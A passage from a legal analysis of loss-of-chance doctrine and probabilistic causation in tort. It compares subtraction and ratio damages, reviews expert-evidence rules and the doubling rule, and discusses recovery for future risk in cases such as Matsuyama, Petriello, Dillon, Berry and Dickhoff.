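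The American Law Institute addresses this question in section 11 of its Restatement on remedies, a companion to its malpractice volume. The 2024 draft adopts subtraction for states that accept the loss-of-chance doctrine, when the plaintiff cannot prove causation in the ordinary way. The drafters explain both methods but, as Pressman reports, they follow the courts and the malpractice volume without deciding which method is better on the merits. They also observe that the apparent dispute over damages "turns out to be a disagreement about the theory of liability."

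A court should use the ratio method if it treats the death as the injury and is unsure who caused it. If it treats the lost chance as the injury, it can subtract, but then it has no good reason to deny damages to patients who recover. Courts usually subtract but award damages only after a bad outcome, which leaves part of the harm uncompensated on either theory. Simons urged the Restatement's drafters to present the ratio method as a real alternative, because endorsing subtraction could entrench it for decades.

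### Full damages above 50%

A family that can meet the preponderance standard receives full damages, even in states that pay for lost chances, so neither formula applies to it. Simons compares five patients for whom negligence adds the same 25 percentage points to the risk of death. The last column shows the results of the usual practice, in which courts use subtraction for families who fail the preponderance standard and award full damages to the rest.

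| Risk without negligence | Risk with negligence | Subtraction | Ratio | Usual award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 25% | 71% | 100% |
| 20% | 45% | 25% | 56% | 100% |
| 30% | 55% | 25% | 45% | 25% |
| 40% | 65% | 25% | 38% | 25% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% | 33% | 25% |

The probability that negligence caused the death falls from 56% for the second patient to 45% for the third. If each life is worth $1 million, the award falls from $1 million to $250,000. The ratio method would reduce this drop but not eliminate it, since the third family would receive about $455,000.

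This asymmetry underlies the complaint about balance in *Fennell*, and two examples from Pressman help show how much doctors overpay. Negligence raises one patient's risk of death from 60% to 100% and another's from 40% to 100%. If 100 patients of each kind die and each life is valued at $1 million, negligence caused 40 deaths in the first group and 60 in the second, so the harm is $100 million.

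- Under the traditional all-or-nothing rule, the higher-risk group's families get nothing and the other families get $1 million each. The total is $100 million.
- If every family is paid in proportion to the probability of causation, one group gets $40 million and the other gets $60 million. The total is again $100 million.
- Under the mixed rule that loss-of-chance states now use, one group gets $40 million and the other gets $100 million. The total is $140 million.

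King wanted awards to be proportional to the lost chance both above and below 50%, and several scholars have agreed with him. No court has officially adopted the idea, but a Missouri trial judge appears to have applied something like it to a patient whose chance of survival fell from 60% to 3%, awarding 57% of full damages when the ordinary rule would have allowed 100%. Simons sees the idea's appeal but suspects that judges would find it too great a departure from the preponderance standard. The idea would also conflict with the current practice of letting plaintiffs choose between seeking full damages on ordinary proof and seeking partial damages for the lost chance.

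### Pressman's two reforms

Pressman proposes paying damages proportionally in all tort cases and would use the ratio method to calculate them. The part of his plan he calls "Expansion" would give partial damages to plaintiffs outside medicine who now get nothing, and the part he calls "Symmetry" would reduce the awards of plaintiffs who now win in full.

Two product cases show how much awards would change. In one, an intrauterine device raised a woman's risk of pelvic inflammatory disease from 3% to somewhere between 3.9% and 5.7%. She developed the disease but received no damages. The ratio method would have given her between 23% and 47% of full damages, depending on which estimate the court accepted. In the other, a swine flu vaccine raised the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, to about 3.4 times its normal level. That plaintiff received full damages, but under Pressman's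 rule he would have received about 71%.

Pressman admits that his rule is not always more efficient than the traditional one. As with the 200 patients, an all-or-nothing rule can produce the right total if overpayment in strong cases offsets underpayment in weak ones. A defendant who can't tell in advance which kind of case he will face then has the same reason to be careful under both rules. Pressman still prefers proportional awards because he thinks it fairer for each person's compensation to reflect the facts of her own case than to depend on whether the probability of causation exceeds 50%. He also thinks his rule deters better when defendants know in advance that the people they endanger will be unable to prove causation.

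Simons supports partial damages in medicine but would not extend them to every case of doubtful causation. He thinks that would be "a cure worse than the disease", because courts would have to hold expensive inquiries into probabilities that nobody can estimate well. Survival rates for different stages of cancer are available, but no study can measure how much a supermarket's overwaxed floor contributed to the fall of a teenager who ran around a corner. Pressman replies that some other fields have good data too, such as research on pesticides and cancer. Even if reliable figures existed in 99% of malpractice cases and only 1% of other cases, he would have judges look at the evidence in each case and refuse claims whose numbers are too speculative, rather than exclude whole areas of law.

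Simons also doubts that courts would want to award damages in ordinary accidents where the defendant's fault probably made no difference. His example is a speeding driver who hits and kills an unconscious person lying in the road, when a car at the legal speed would probably have killed the person too. Pressman suspects that such examples trouble people because data are lacking. If good evidence showed that speeding accounted for a fifth of such deaths, he sees no reason to refuse a fifth of the damages, since courts already award equally small shares in malpractice cases.

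Simons's remaining objection concerns incentives. A doctor treating very sick patients may know that none of them could ever prove causation, and Simons gives this "pocket of immunity" as one of his main reasons for allowing partial damages. The owner of a boat without life preservers can't be sure of escaping liability in this way. A passenger who falls overboard might drown before a life preserver could help, or might stay afloat long enough to be saved by one. Since the owner can't know which will happen, the ordinary rule already gives him a reason to buy life preservers.

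Pressman answers that pockets of immunity also exist outside medicine, and one of his examples seems to fit. A company's pesticide raises the risk of a cancer from 1% to 1.8% among the people exposed to it. Negligence accounts for 44% of the cases among them, so no victim can meet the preponderance standard with those figures. A company that has read the research can work this out before it sprays.

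The pesticide example makes it hard to defend a rule confined to doctors, but it doesn't show that courts should award proportional damages for every accident. If courts judged the data case by case, anyone with a weak claim could hire an expert to produce a percentage. Pressman concedes that if proportional awards cost more to administer, they would be less efficient wherever defendants can't predict which cases they will face. The case for Expansion is therefore strongest where the same risk recurs, good statistics exist, and the defendant can foresee that nobody will be able to prove causation.

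### When the percentages are very small

The ratio method can produce a substantial award from a small added risk. Simons considers a patient with a 3% background risk of death, to which negligence adds one percentage point. If the patient dies, the probability that negligence was the cause is 1 ÷ 4, so the family would receive 25% of full damages. On a $1 million claim that is $250,000, compared with $10,000 under the subtraction method.

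Simons doesn't think this result of the ratio method is absurd. He compares it to a regulator's ban on a workplace practice that adds 1% to the risk of injury and has no benefit. The totals for a large group of patients support his view. Among 10,000 such patients, negligence would kill 100 and do $100 million of harm. The 400 bereaved families would collect all $100 million under the ratio method, but only $4 million under subtraction.

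He worries that when the absolute percentages are very small, the statistics behind them may be much less reliable, and he thinks a court could then justifiably refuse even partial damages. If the estimate of the added risk could be wrong by one percentage point in either direction, the family's share in the 30%-to-45% example would still be between 32% and 35%, but the share for the patient with a 3% background risk could be anywhere from nothing to 40%. In Weil's clinical-trial example, an error of a tenth of a percentage point would change the $2 billion award by $1 billion.

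## What evidence of a probability do courts accept?

The award in *Matsuyama* was based on a 37.5% chance of survival, which the jurors chose from a range on the verdict form. The trial judge had noted the lowest and highest survival rates that the medical experts gave for each stage of stomach cancer. He told the jurors to pick a number within the range for whichever stage they thought Matsuyama had reached when Birnbaum was first negligent. They chose stage 2, for which the form allowed 25% to 50%, and picked the midpoint. The family received $328,125 for the lost chance, but would have received $218,750 at 25% or $437,500 at 50%.

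Marshall thought the judge should have left the ranges off the form, since weighing conflicting evidence is the jury's job. But she did not object to the numbers themselves, writing that survival rates "are not random guesses." Researchers gather and analyze the data, doctors accept the results and use them in diagnosis and treatment, and an expert applies them to the facts of the patient's case.

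### Where survival rates come from

Doctors assign a cancer a stage based on the tumor, nearby lymph nodes and any spread to other organs. Researchers can then count how many patients diagnosed at each stage are alive five years later. In *Matsuyama*, the opposing experts gave similar figures.

| Stage | Plaintiff's expert | Defense expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% to 80% | 60% to 90% |
| 2 | 30% to 50% | 25% to 40% |
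| 3 | 10% to 20% | up to 10% |
| 4 | under 4% | under 5% |

They disagreed about which row Matsuyama belonged in. Stuart Finkel, for the family, thought that the cancer was at an early stage in 1995 and that a proper test would have found it. Mark Peppercorn, for the defense, testified that Matsuyama had an unusual cancer with "a different biology", which causes no symptoms until it is advanced. If he was right, ordinary stomach cancer patients were the wrong reference class, and their early-stage survival rates did not apply to Matsuyama. Peppercorn also pointed out that oncologists stage a cancer to choose a treatment, not to make actuarial predictions, but the jury believed Finkel.

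Under Marshall's approach, an expert must choose a medically sensible measure of a good outcome, find the relevant survival rates, and fit them to the patient. Five-year survival is the standard measure for stomach cancer, but courts have used ten-year survival for breast cancer, and an Indiana court counted lost years of life expectancy. Defendants can challenge the figures before trial, in cross-examination, or through their own expert.

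Massachusetts plaintiffs lost earlier cases for lack of such evidence. In 1934, the state's highest court ruled against the family of a patient whose doctor had missed scarlet fever, because no evidence showed any probability that proper care would have helped. Medicine has better records now, and the state's jury instruction, *Loss of Chance* (2022), allows recovery only if there is data that "the relevant medical community has obtained, analyzed scientifically and accepted." It also directs jurors to rely on expert testimony, not their own knowledge.

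The instruction quotes *Curreri v. Isihara*, a 2011 Massachusetts Appeals Court case in which a patient saw several clinicians over seven months before a biopsy revealed lung cancer, by then at stage 3B. The family had evidence that the tumor had been smaller earlier and therefore easier to treat. The court held that this was not enough, because a jury can't calculate a lost chance without a probability of survival. But it ordered a new trial because the trial judge had wrongly excluded testimony that the cancer was no worse than stage 2 at the earlier date. An expert may therefore infer the earlier stage even without a scan from that time, but the jury also needs evidence of the survival rate for that stage.

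### A case without a percentage, and one with a range

Oklahoma allows a family to take a claim further without putting a number on the lost chance. Allan McKellips, a 61-year-old minister, went to a Tulsa emergency room with chest pain in July 1981. The doctor diagnosed gastritis and sent him home, and he died of cardiac arrest that evening. The family's expert said that keeping McKellips in the hospital would not have prevented the heart attack but would "unquestionably" have improved his chances. The expert found it difficult to say whether a hospital stay would have changed the outcome.

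Justice Hodges (1987), in *McKellips v. Saint Francis Hosp., Inc*, held that this testimony was enough for a jury to consider causation. For damages, he also wanted statistics, combined with evidence linking them to the patient. He did not trust a jury to discount the award by common sense alone, so he adopted the subtraction method. A family whose only expert can't give a percentage may therefore win on causation but have no percentage by which to multiply the damages, and Hodges did not explain what the jury should do in that case.

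An Iowa court accepted an expert's estimate that ranged from 50% to 80%. Elaine DeBurkarte, whose sister had died of breast cancer, found a lump in August 1981. Her doctor ordered an X-ray, which showed no cancer, and told her she had a cyst. Nine months later he sent her to a surgeon, who found cancer. By the time of the trial it had spread to her bones, and she had no chance of surviving ten years. Her expert testified that if a surgeon had removed the lump in September 1981, her chance would have been at least even, and as high as 80% according to the medical literature.

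In *DeBurkarte v. Louvar* (Lavorato, 1986), the court upheld the verdict for the patient. The survival figures mattered only if she already had a detectable cancer in September 1981, and a defense expert had calculated from the tumor's growth that it began that December. On cross-examination, he conceded that the cancer could have taken three or four times as long to grow as he had assumed, which was enough for the jury to reject his date.

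A wide range is still usable if every figure in it leads to the same legal result. DeBurkarte's range nearly met that condition. At any figure above 50%, the doctor had probably deprived her of ten-year survival, and she could have won under the ordinary standard of proof. But at exactly 50%, the evidence was tied, and a tie goes to the defendant.

### Mistakes with numbers

Lavorato nevertheless described a chance of "at least fifty and as high as eighty percent" as not better than even, and used the case to adopt the loss-of-chance doctrine. Three of his colleagues objected that it was an ordinary malpractice case and that lost chances had never been an issue at trial. The trial judge hadn't asked the jurors to put a percentage on the chance of survival. They valued the damages at $450,000 and took off 10% for DeBurkarte's share of the fault, and one can't tell from the verdict what chance,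 if any, they had in mind.

Judges also misread the statistics in scientific studies. In a 2011 ruling on the diabetes drug Avandia, reproduced on the legal blog Schachtman Law, a federal judge took a trial's p-value of 0.08 to mean a 92% likelihood that the difference between the two groups of patients "was not the result of mere chance." A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the drug has no effect, so the 92% is not a probability of causation. To find the probability that the drug has an effect, one would also need to know how plausible the effect was before the trial and how often a trial of that size would detect it.

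In 2005 Lars Noah, a law professor, catalogued mathematical errors in loss-of-chance cases. Gentry (2022), in *Damned Causation*, traces the trouble to a mismatch between legal questions and the answers available from statistics. She argues that courts have responded with arbitrary rules about statistical evidence, which can leave whole categories of injury without compensation. She thinks the loss-of-chance doctrine worsens the underlying misunderstanding of probability. The Iowa and Avandia rulings partly support her, since they show that a judge can draw the wrong conclusion from good data. But the verdict in *Matsuyama* is harder to fault on this ground, because both sides' experts offered similar rates and the jury chose a figure between them.

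### The general rules on experts

In federal court, the judge decides whether the jury will hear an expert. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets four conditions: the expert's knowledge must help the jury, the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data, the methods must be reliable, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. An amendment that took effect in December 2023 made explicit that the party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets all four. Its drafters were concerned that some judges had been leaving it to the jury to decide whether an expert had enough data or had applied a method properly. Many states have similar rules.

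Judges assess reliability using four factors from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. They ask whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, what its error rate is and what standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. The factors are a guide, and a method does not have to satisfy all of them. Cancer survival rates do well on all four because researchers can compare predicted rates with outcomes in later patients, the studies appear in journals, the margin of error is calculable, and oncologists rely on the results.

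The phrase "more likely than not" in Rule 702 applies to the quality of the evidence, not the size of the probability. A judge could admit an expert's estimate of a 2% risk after finding it very likely that the estimate is reliable. Marshall reasoned the same way about survival rates.

Federal judges can also consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the courts' research agency publishes with the National Academies. Its fourth edition came out at the end of 2025. The manual's guide to statistics has long warned judges against misreading p-values the way the Avandia ruling did, and its guide to epidemiology explains how a study of many people bears on the cause of one person's illness.

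### The doubling rule

A court can reject even a reliable estimate if the probability is too low to prove what the law requires. After the Supreme Court's decision, *Daubert* went back to a federal appeals court in California. The plaintiffs were children with limb defects whose mothers had taken Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. About one baby in 1,000 has such a defect without the drug, so the court held that the plaintiffs needed evidence of a rate above two in 1,000 among exposed babies. As Pressman recounts, the court excluded their experts' testimony as irrelevant to proving that Bendectin had probably caused the children's injuries.

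This is the doubling rule, which applies the arithmetic from *Herskovits* to a study of a population. If R is the total risk divided by the background risk, the probability that the exposure caused a given case is

(C − B) ÷ C = 1 − 1/R

A plaintiff who relies on the statistics alone therefore needs R to be above 2. Federal courts decided both of Pressman's product cases in 1986. In *Manko v. United States*, the swine flu vaccine case, R was about 3.4, which makes the probability of causation 71%, and the plaintiff won full damages. In *Marder v. G.D. Searle & Co.*, the intrauterine device case, R was between 1.3 and 1.9, so the probability was at most 47%, and the plaintiff received nothing. The court did not need to choose between the estimates, because even the highest was below 2.

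Like the ratio method, the rule can produce a large award for an added risk that is tiny in absolute terms. If Bendectin had raised the rate of limb defects from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000, the added risk would have been 0.2%, but the drug would probably have caused any given defect among the exposed children. Weil's clinical-trial example also uses a figure of 0.2%, but in the Bendectin case each child's defect would have occurred and researchers could have counted the cases.

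Estimating the probability of a rare harm by counting cases requires a large sample. Suppose a drug has no effect on a defect that occurs once in 1,000 births. Researchers who studied 1,000 exposed babies would expect one case, but they would have a 26% chance of finding two or more and concluding that the risk had at least doubled. If they studied 20,000, they would expect 20 cases and would almost never find 40 by chance. The larger sample gives a more reliable estimate, even though the probability is just as small.

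The doubling rule can also be wrong about causation. It assumes that the exposed and unexposed people are otherwise alike, and that either the exposure or the background risk caused each case, but not both. Simons sets aside cases in which a toxic chemical and other environmental factors together worsen an illness, because these cases raise different policy questions. The formula can also mislead when an exposure makes a disease develop earlier. Suppose a chemical gives people at 50 a cancer they would otherwise have developed at 65. A study that follows everyone to 70 would find the same number of cases with and without the chemical, so R would be 1, even though the exposed patients had lost 15 healthy years.

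Geistfeld sees a problem with using the rule to end a case. Pressman reports his example of a plaintiff whose reliable statistics show that the defendant's negligence increased the risk, but not by enough to satisfy the preponderance standard. Geistfeld asks why this plaintiff should recover nothing if a malpractice plaintiff can recover partial damages on similar evidence. Unreliable data can't be the reason, because the court in his example has assumed that the data are reliable.

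### From the group to the person

Justice Brachtenbach's blue and yellow cabs in *Herskovits* illustrate the objection that a statistic describes a group and leaves open what happened to the plaintiff. In *Wollen v Depaul Health Center*, a 1992 Missouri case, the patient had stomach cancer, as Matsuyama did, and would have had a 30% chance of cure with a correct diagnosis. The Missouri Supreme Court allowed a loss-of-chance claim but would not let the family bring it under the wrongful death statute, because the statistics could not prove that the missed diagnosis had killed him. Marshall answered that the Missouri judges had treated the death as the injury. If the lost chance is the injury, the statistics are evidence of what the patient lost. In *Gregg v Scott*, a 2005 cancer case, English judges also had to decide what population figures prove about one patient.

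Marshall also borrowed King's reply that the traditional rule requires the patient to have had a better-than-even chance, which a court can hardly determine without statistics. A judge who distrusts statistics would therefore also have to distrust many ordinary malpractice verdicts.

The objection is stronger when the plaintiff differs from the people in the study. Suppose a company's negligence adds 1.5 percentage points to each exposed person's risk of a lung disease. Half of these people are smokers, whose background risk is 5%, and the other half are nonsmokers, whose background risk is 1%.

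| Reference class | Risk without exposure | Risk with exposure | Probability that exposure caused a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3% | 4.5% | 33% |
| Smokers | 5% | 6.5% | 23% |
| Nonsmokers | 1% | 2.5% | 60% |

Under the doubling rule, a nonsmoker loses if she sues with the figures for everyone but wins full damages with the figures for nonsmokers. All three rows are accurate, but the last is the best evidence about her because it accounts for a fact that changes her risk. Figures for nonsmokers of her own age and medical history would be better still, but eventually the group becomes too small to study, and the expert has to decide which details matter. Peppercorn's argument about Matsuyama's "different biology" concerned that choice. Hodges requires evidence linking the statistics to the patient, so an expert has to address the choice openly.

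### Borrowing a test from the law of damages

Pressman proposes that courts exclude bad numbers case by case, using a rule they already apply to damages. Under that rule, once a plaintiff has proved a loss, the amount only has to be more than speculative. He cites a South Dakota decision that equates speculative damages with "grossly conjectural" ones.

Under Pressman's proposal, a judge would ask whether data on the relevant risks exist, how reliable they are, and how much it would cost to investigate them. If the percentages were too speculative, the court would go back to the preponderance standard. A plaintiff with less than a 50% probability of causation would therefore get nothing unless she could establish the percentages, while a plaintiff with more than 50% would get full damages unless the defendant could establish percentages that justified a reduction. This would give each side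 a reason to find good data when the data would help it.

Pressman thinks the speculativeness test is clear enough because judges have long applied it in tort and contract cases. But they have mostly applied it to the amount of damages, after finding the defendant responsible. Courts are lenient about the amount because the defendant is a proven wrongdoer, and Pressman acknowledges that this reason may not extend to causation. He relies instead on his general case for partial damages. A judge who accepts that case would find the test useful for sorting good estimates from bad ones, but the test is not by itself a reason to award money for a probability.

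It also gives little guidance on how to sort them. Marshall's opinion is more specific, since it explains where a survival rate comes from and who uses it. A judge could treat a number's source and users as evidence that it is not speculative, whether or not the case involved medicine.

### When nobody has counted the outcomes

The percentages in *Matsuyama*, *Manko* and *Marder* came from comparing people who had fallen ill or died with people who had not. Engineers often have to estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened, and so does anyone estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe.

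A clean safety record puts only a rough upper limit on the risk of disaster. Suppose engineers run a new kind of machine 500 times without a disaster. If the risk on each run were 0.2%, the chance of getting through all 500 would be 37%. If it were 0.6%, the chance would be 5%. The record therefore makes a risk far above 0.6% unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the risk is 0.2%, 0.02% or zero.

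Engineers break an accident into steps and estimate the probability of each one. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 runs, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million runs. But if a power cut disables all three, and power cuts happen once in 1,000 runs, the risk is about a thousand times higher. Testing each safeguard separately can confirm the one-in-100 figures without revealing this shared weakness. An expert can therefore have good data for every part of a model and still badly misjudge the overall risk.

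In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the leading American decision on engineering judgment, the Supreme Court extended *Daubert* from scientists to all experts. A tire had blown out on a minivan, killing a passenger. The family's expert examined the tire by sight and touch and concluded that it was defective because he found too few signs that the owner had driven on it while underinflated. The Court accepted that expertise can come from experience, but it upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the testimony because the expert had not shown that his method was reliable for deciding why this particular tire had failed. The justices wanted experts to be as rigorous in court as people in their field are in ordinary work.

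*Kumho Tire* concerned the cause of a past accident, so it does not settle how courts should treat a forecast. Its test would still favor a model that engineers use for real decisions over one that an expert built for a lawsuit. But professional use may not be enough if the profession's purpose differs from the court's. In *Allen v. Pennsylvania Engineering Corp.* (1996), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of experts who blamed a hospital worker's brain cancer on ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilize equipment. The experts noted that regulators classified the gas as a carcinogen, but the court replied that an agency trying to prevent harm can reasonably act on weaker proof than a plaintiff needs for damages.

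A plaintiff without recorded outcomes might argue that the defendant should bear the uncertainty, as courts have accepted in medical cases. When Birnbaum's lawyers complained that Finkel could not say how long Matsuyama would have lived with proper care, Marshall replied that nobody could know because Birnbaum had been negligent. *Reopening the Discussion of the Loss of Opportunity Doctrine in New Hampshire* (Lajoie 2015) summarizes a later article in which King proposed allowing loss-of-chance claims only if the defendant's wrongdoing is the reason it is not feasible to tell whether the better outcome would have happened. The argument is weaker when an estimate is uncertain because the technology is new, since a careful company would have had no more experience to draw on. It is somewhat stronger if the company could have run tests and chose not to.

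Plaintiffs still need evidence of a probability when the alleged negligence contributed to the uncertainty. In *Curreri*, the late diagnosis was part of the reason for the uncertainty about the patient's cancer, but his family still needed a survival rate.

### Six tests for an estimate

Each question below comes from a case in which the answer mattered or the judges explained why they were satisfied. No court has adopted the questions as a single test.

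| Question | Case | What the court or jury did |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone recorded the outcomes? | *Curreri* | The court required a survival rate and would not accept testimony that the tumor had been smaller and easier to treat. |
| Is the reference class a good fit? | *Matsuyama* | The jury rejected the defense's claim that this patient's cancer was unlike the usual kind. |
| Do professionals use such figures in their own work? | *Matsuyama* | The court relied on testimony from all the medical witnesses that doctors commonly use stages and survival rates for stomach cancer. |
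| Has an expert applied the figures to this person? | *McKellips* | The court wanted evidence linking the statistics to the patient before the jury set damages. |
| Is the range narrow enough to decide the issue? | *Marder* | The estimates ran from 1.3 to 1.9 times the background risk, and the plaintiff lost at either end. |
| Does the probability depend on what this defendant did wrong? | *DeBurkarte* | The court looked for evidence that the cancer was already detectable when the doctor failed to order a biopsy. |

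## Will a court pay for a harm that has not happened yet?

Most of the patients in the cases discussed so far had died by the time of the trial, so the court knew the outcome and was unsure only about its cause. When a plaintiff does not yet know whether the harm will come, American courts usually look first at whether the defendant has already injured her. Many courts will add damages for the risk of worse harm later if he has, but most will dismiss the case if he hasn't.

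### A risk on top of an injury

Ann Petriello was 16 weeks pregnant in April 1984 when an ultrasound showed that the fetus had died. Her obstetrician, Roy Kalman, operated to remove it. According to her expert, he used too much force with a suction device, which tore through her uterus and drew in part of her small intestine. A surgeon removed about a foot of intestine and joined the ends, which probably left adhesions, bands of scar tissue that can block the bowel. The surgeon thought a blockage was a remote possibility, but her expert, citing two studies, put the risk between 8% and 16%.

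In *Petriello v. Kalman* (1990), Justice Shea upheld an instruction that let the jury compensate Petriello for the risk of a future blockage. Until then, Connecticut had followed the traditional rule, under which a plaintiff collects for a future complication only if it is more likely than not, and then collects as if it were certain. Shea objected that this rule fully compensates many people who never develop the complication and gives nothing to many who do. Under his new rule, the plaintiff receives the damages for the complication multiplied by its probability. If a blockage would justify damages of $200,000 and the risk is 12%, the plaintiff receives $24,000. Petriello could also recover for her fear of a blockage, because the evidence of the risk showed that the fear was reasonable.

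She still had to prove that Kalman's negligence had injured her and that the injury had raised her risk. She did not have to prove that a blockage was probable, because she was seeking damages for the risk, not the blockage itself. Shea compared the medical studies to the life-expectancy tables that courts routinely use to value permanent injuries. He also thought that multiplying damages by the probability of harm was fairer to defendants, who had been paying in full for complications with a 51% chance of occurring. Read literally, his holding allows awards for risks below 50% and reduces awards for risks above it. King and Pressman want courts to treat lost chances the same way.

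Illinois followed in a case about a broken catheter. A surgeon had placed a 16-centimeter catheter in a vein near Diane Dillon's collarbone for chemotherapy. In 1990 he took out only seven centimeters of it. The rest traveled to her heart, where the tip lodged in the wall and the other end floated free. All but one of the experts thought trying to remove the fragment would be more dangerous than leaving it. Doctors estimated her risk of infection at anywhere from nearly zero to 20%, and her risk of an irregular heartbeat at below 5%. She had suffered neither by the time of the trial. The jury awarded $3 million for pain and suffering and $500,000 for the increased risk of future injuries.

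In *Dillon v. Evanston Hospital* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court overruled its own decisions from 1909 and 1922 and held that Dillon could recover damages for the risk of future injury. The judges reasoned that doctors could estimate such risks much better than 80 years earlier. But they ordered a new trial on the $500,000 award because nobody had told the jurors that the amount had to reflect the probability of the injury. Chief Justice Harrison thought the word "risk" was enough of an instruction, since one dictionary definition is the amount that may be lost multiplied by the probability of losing it.

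The verdict suggests that the majority was right to worry. If the jurors considered only infection and put the risk at 20%, their $500,000 award implies a loss of $2.5 million from an infection. If they put the risk at 2%, it implies a loss of $25 million. The range in the evidence was also a problem. Even a correct instruction would have left the jury free to choose a risk close to zero or one of 20%, and the court didn't discuss how to choose between them. Illinois judges have continued to review these awards closely. In *Foley v. Fletcher* (2005), the Illinois Appellate Court affirmed the general verdict for the family of a girl with cerebral palsy but vacated a $1 million award for her increased risk of future injury.

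The *Dillon* court acknowledged that most states still followed the traditional rule, although it saw a trend away from that rule. It quoted a New Jersey court's 1957 defense of the rule, which held that a merely possible complication "is a risk which the injured person must bear" because courts cannot do reasonably efficient justice with conjecture. That is a fair objection to a guess, but a weaker one to Petriello's 8% to 16% risk, which came from medical studies, as did the survival rates in *Matsuyama*.

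The participants in Weil's clinical trial are already ill, so they would meet the present-injury requirement. But Petriello and Dillon received money for harm that their own injuries might later cause them. A catastrophe caused by the AI system would not be a complication of the participants' illness, and most of its victims would be other people.

### A risk without an injury

Until 2008, about 80% of the pipes connecting Chicago homes to the water mains were lead. The city treats its water with a chemical that coats the inside of the pipes, but construction work can disturb the coating. In 2008 the city began replacing more than 900 miles of old mains. It did not tell residents until 2013 to flush their taps after the work. In 2016 a routine checkup found raised lead levels in the blood of Gordon Berry's two-year-old granddaughter, who lived with him. Tests of his water found up to 30.8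 parts per billion of lead, about twice the level at which federal regulators recommend action.

Berry and another resident sued on behalf of everyone living where the city had replaced mains or meters. They wanted a fund to pay for medical tests. Neither man claimed that anyone then living in his household was ill.

In *Berry v. City of Chicago* (2020), Chief Justice Burke ruled that residents seeking the cost of medical tests had no case. Once a plaintiff has a bodily injury, a court can add damages for future risk, but risk alone is not an injury. The residents conceded this and argued that needing tests was different from being at risk, but Burke thought it was the same claim. She noted that almost anything a person does can create some risk for others. In her view, the main purpose of tort law is to compensate people when a risk turns into harm, not to punish or deter the creation of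 the risk. She added that requiring harm gives judges and juries a workable standard, keeps trivial claims out of court and reduces the threat of unlimited liability.

Together with *Dillon*, the decision can produce the odd result that Illinois courts compensate a woman with a catheter fragment in her heart for a 2% risk of infection but not a healthy person for a 20% risk of cancer. The injury requirement limits plaintiffs to people whom the defendant has physically harmed, who would have a reason to sue anyway, but it does not measure how serious a risk is.

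*Berry* was also a weak case for changing the rule, because the residents alleged only that the construction work had made contamination more likely, not that everyone in the class had drunk contaminated water. By contrast, a family that has been drinking solvent from its well can at least prove it was exposed.

Burke's account of the purpose of tort law would be a serious obstacle to Weil's argument, because Weil justifies awards scaled to a catastrophe by their effect on the developer's incentives. A judge who shares Burke's view would want to know whom the money compensates, and for what.

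### Patients who are alive at trial

Late-diagnosis cases are harder to classify. The doctor did not cause the disease, but the delay let it progress and worsened the patient's prospects, and at trial nobody knows whether she will survive.

In June 1993, JoAnn Alexander had a chest X-ray that her orthopedic surgeon's office required before hip surgery. It showed a spot on her right lung, but the report went into her file and nobody acted on it. The next spring she began spitting up blood, and a biopsy revealed lung cancer that had spread to a lymph node. Chemotherapy and radiation put the disease into remission. The trial court dismissed her suit because, in its view, a patient in remission had suffered no compensable injury.

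In *Joann & Jack Alexander v. D. Kevin Scheid, M.D.* (2000), Justice Boehm reversed that ruling for the Indiana Supreme Court. One doctor had testified that if Joann Alexander's cancer returned, she would die of it. Boehm did not require her to wait for a relapse before suing over what he called "a daily threat of impending death." The growing tumor had also destroyed healthy lung tissue, so she had a present injury, and he did not have to decide whether a patient without one could sue.

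It was difficult to calculate damages from the evidence. The doctors thought she had a 60% to 80% chance of full recovery at the time of the X-ray, and a 10% to 30% chance of surviving five years by the time she was diagnosed. One figure can't be subtracted from the other, because full recovery is a better outcome than surviving five years. Boehm wanted both converted into life expectancies and the jury to price the lost years. He assumed this was possible but did not show how.

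A Minnesota court reached a similar result in Jocelyn Dickhoff's case. When Jocelyn was about two weeks old, her mother noticed a small lump on the baby's buttock, and she says she raised it with the family doctor at several checkups. The doctor sent Jocelyn to a specialist when she was a year old, and tests showed a rare and aggressive cancer. The family's expert put her chance of survival at 40%, and said it would have been at least 60% with a prompt diagnosis.

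Jocelyn's parents denied that they were suing over a lost chance. They said the delay had deprived her of a cure, since her survival had gone from probable to improbable. Crossing the 50% line in this way does not satisfy the preponderance standard, although the state's court of appeals had accepted a version of the argument. Of 100 children like Jocelyn, 40 would die after a prompt diagnosis and 60 after a late one, so the delay would account for 20 of the 60 deaths, or one in three.

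In *Dickhoff v. Green* (2013), Justice Anderson treated the claim as one for loss of chance and allowed it to proceed. He regarded the lost chance as an injury in its own right. He would exclude a "token" reduction, but thought 20 percentage points was plainly more than that. Two of his colleagues dissented, objecting that he was greatly expanding doctors' liability. He answered that the available studies had found no significant effect on court congestion or malpractice insurance in states with the doctrine. In *Doctor-Patient Relationship* (2013), Stein called the decision "immensely important" for recognizing an increased risk of death as something a patient can sue over.

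In *Claudet*, a 1995 Louisiana case, negligence had raised a living patient's risk of death from 25% to 58%, and the court awarded 33% of full damages to match the 33-point increase. A Nebraska court ruled differently in Mary Cohan's case. A radiologist read her 2009 mammogram as normal, and a year later doctors found a tumor more than seven centimeters wide and cancer in 19 lymph nodes. According to Midpage's summary of *Cohan v. Medical Imaging Consultants*, the evidence put her risk of recurrence within ten years at about 75%, compared with 30% if the radiologist had caught the cancer.

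The Nebraska Supreme Court refused to award damages for Cohan's lost chance, the added 45 percentage points, but it ordered a new trial on her physical and emotional harm because she had evidence that the tumor had grown and spread during the delay. It also found no error in letting the jury hear about her risk of recurrence. According to *Cohan v. Medical Imaging Consultants (supplemental opinion)*, the trial judge had admitted that testimony only to show that early discovery leads to a better prognosis.

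The table compares the four patients. The fourth column gives the probability that negligence would be the cause if the patient later died or, in Cohan's case, if the cancer returned. Boehm used the figures for Alexander as an illustration, and they mix his two measures of survival.

| Case | Risk without negligence | Risk with negligence | Probability of causation if the harm occurs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
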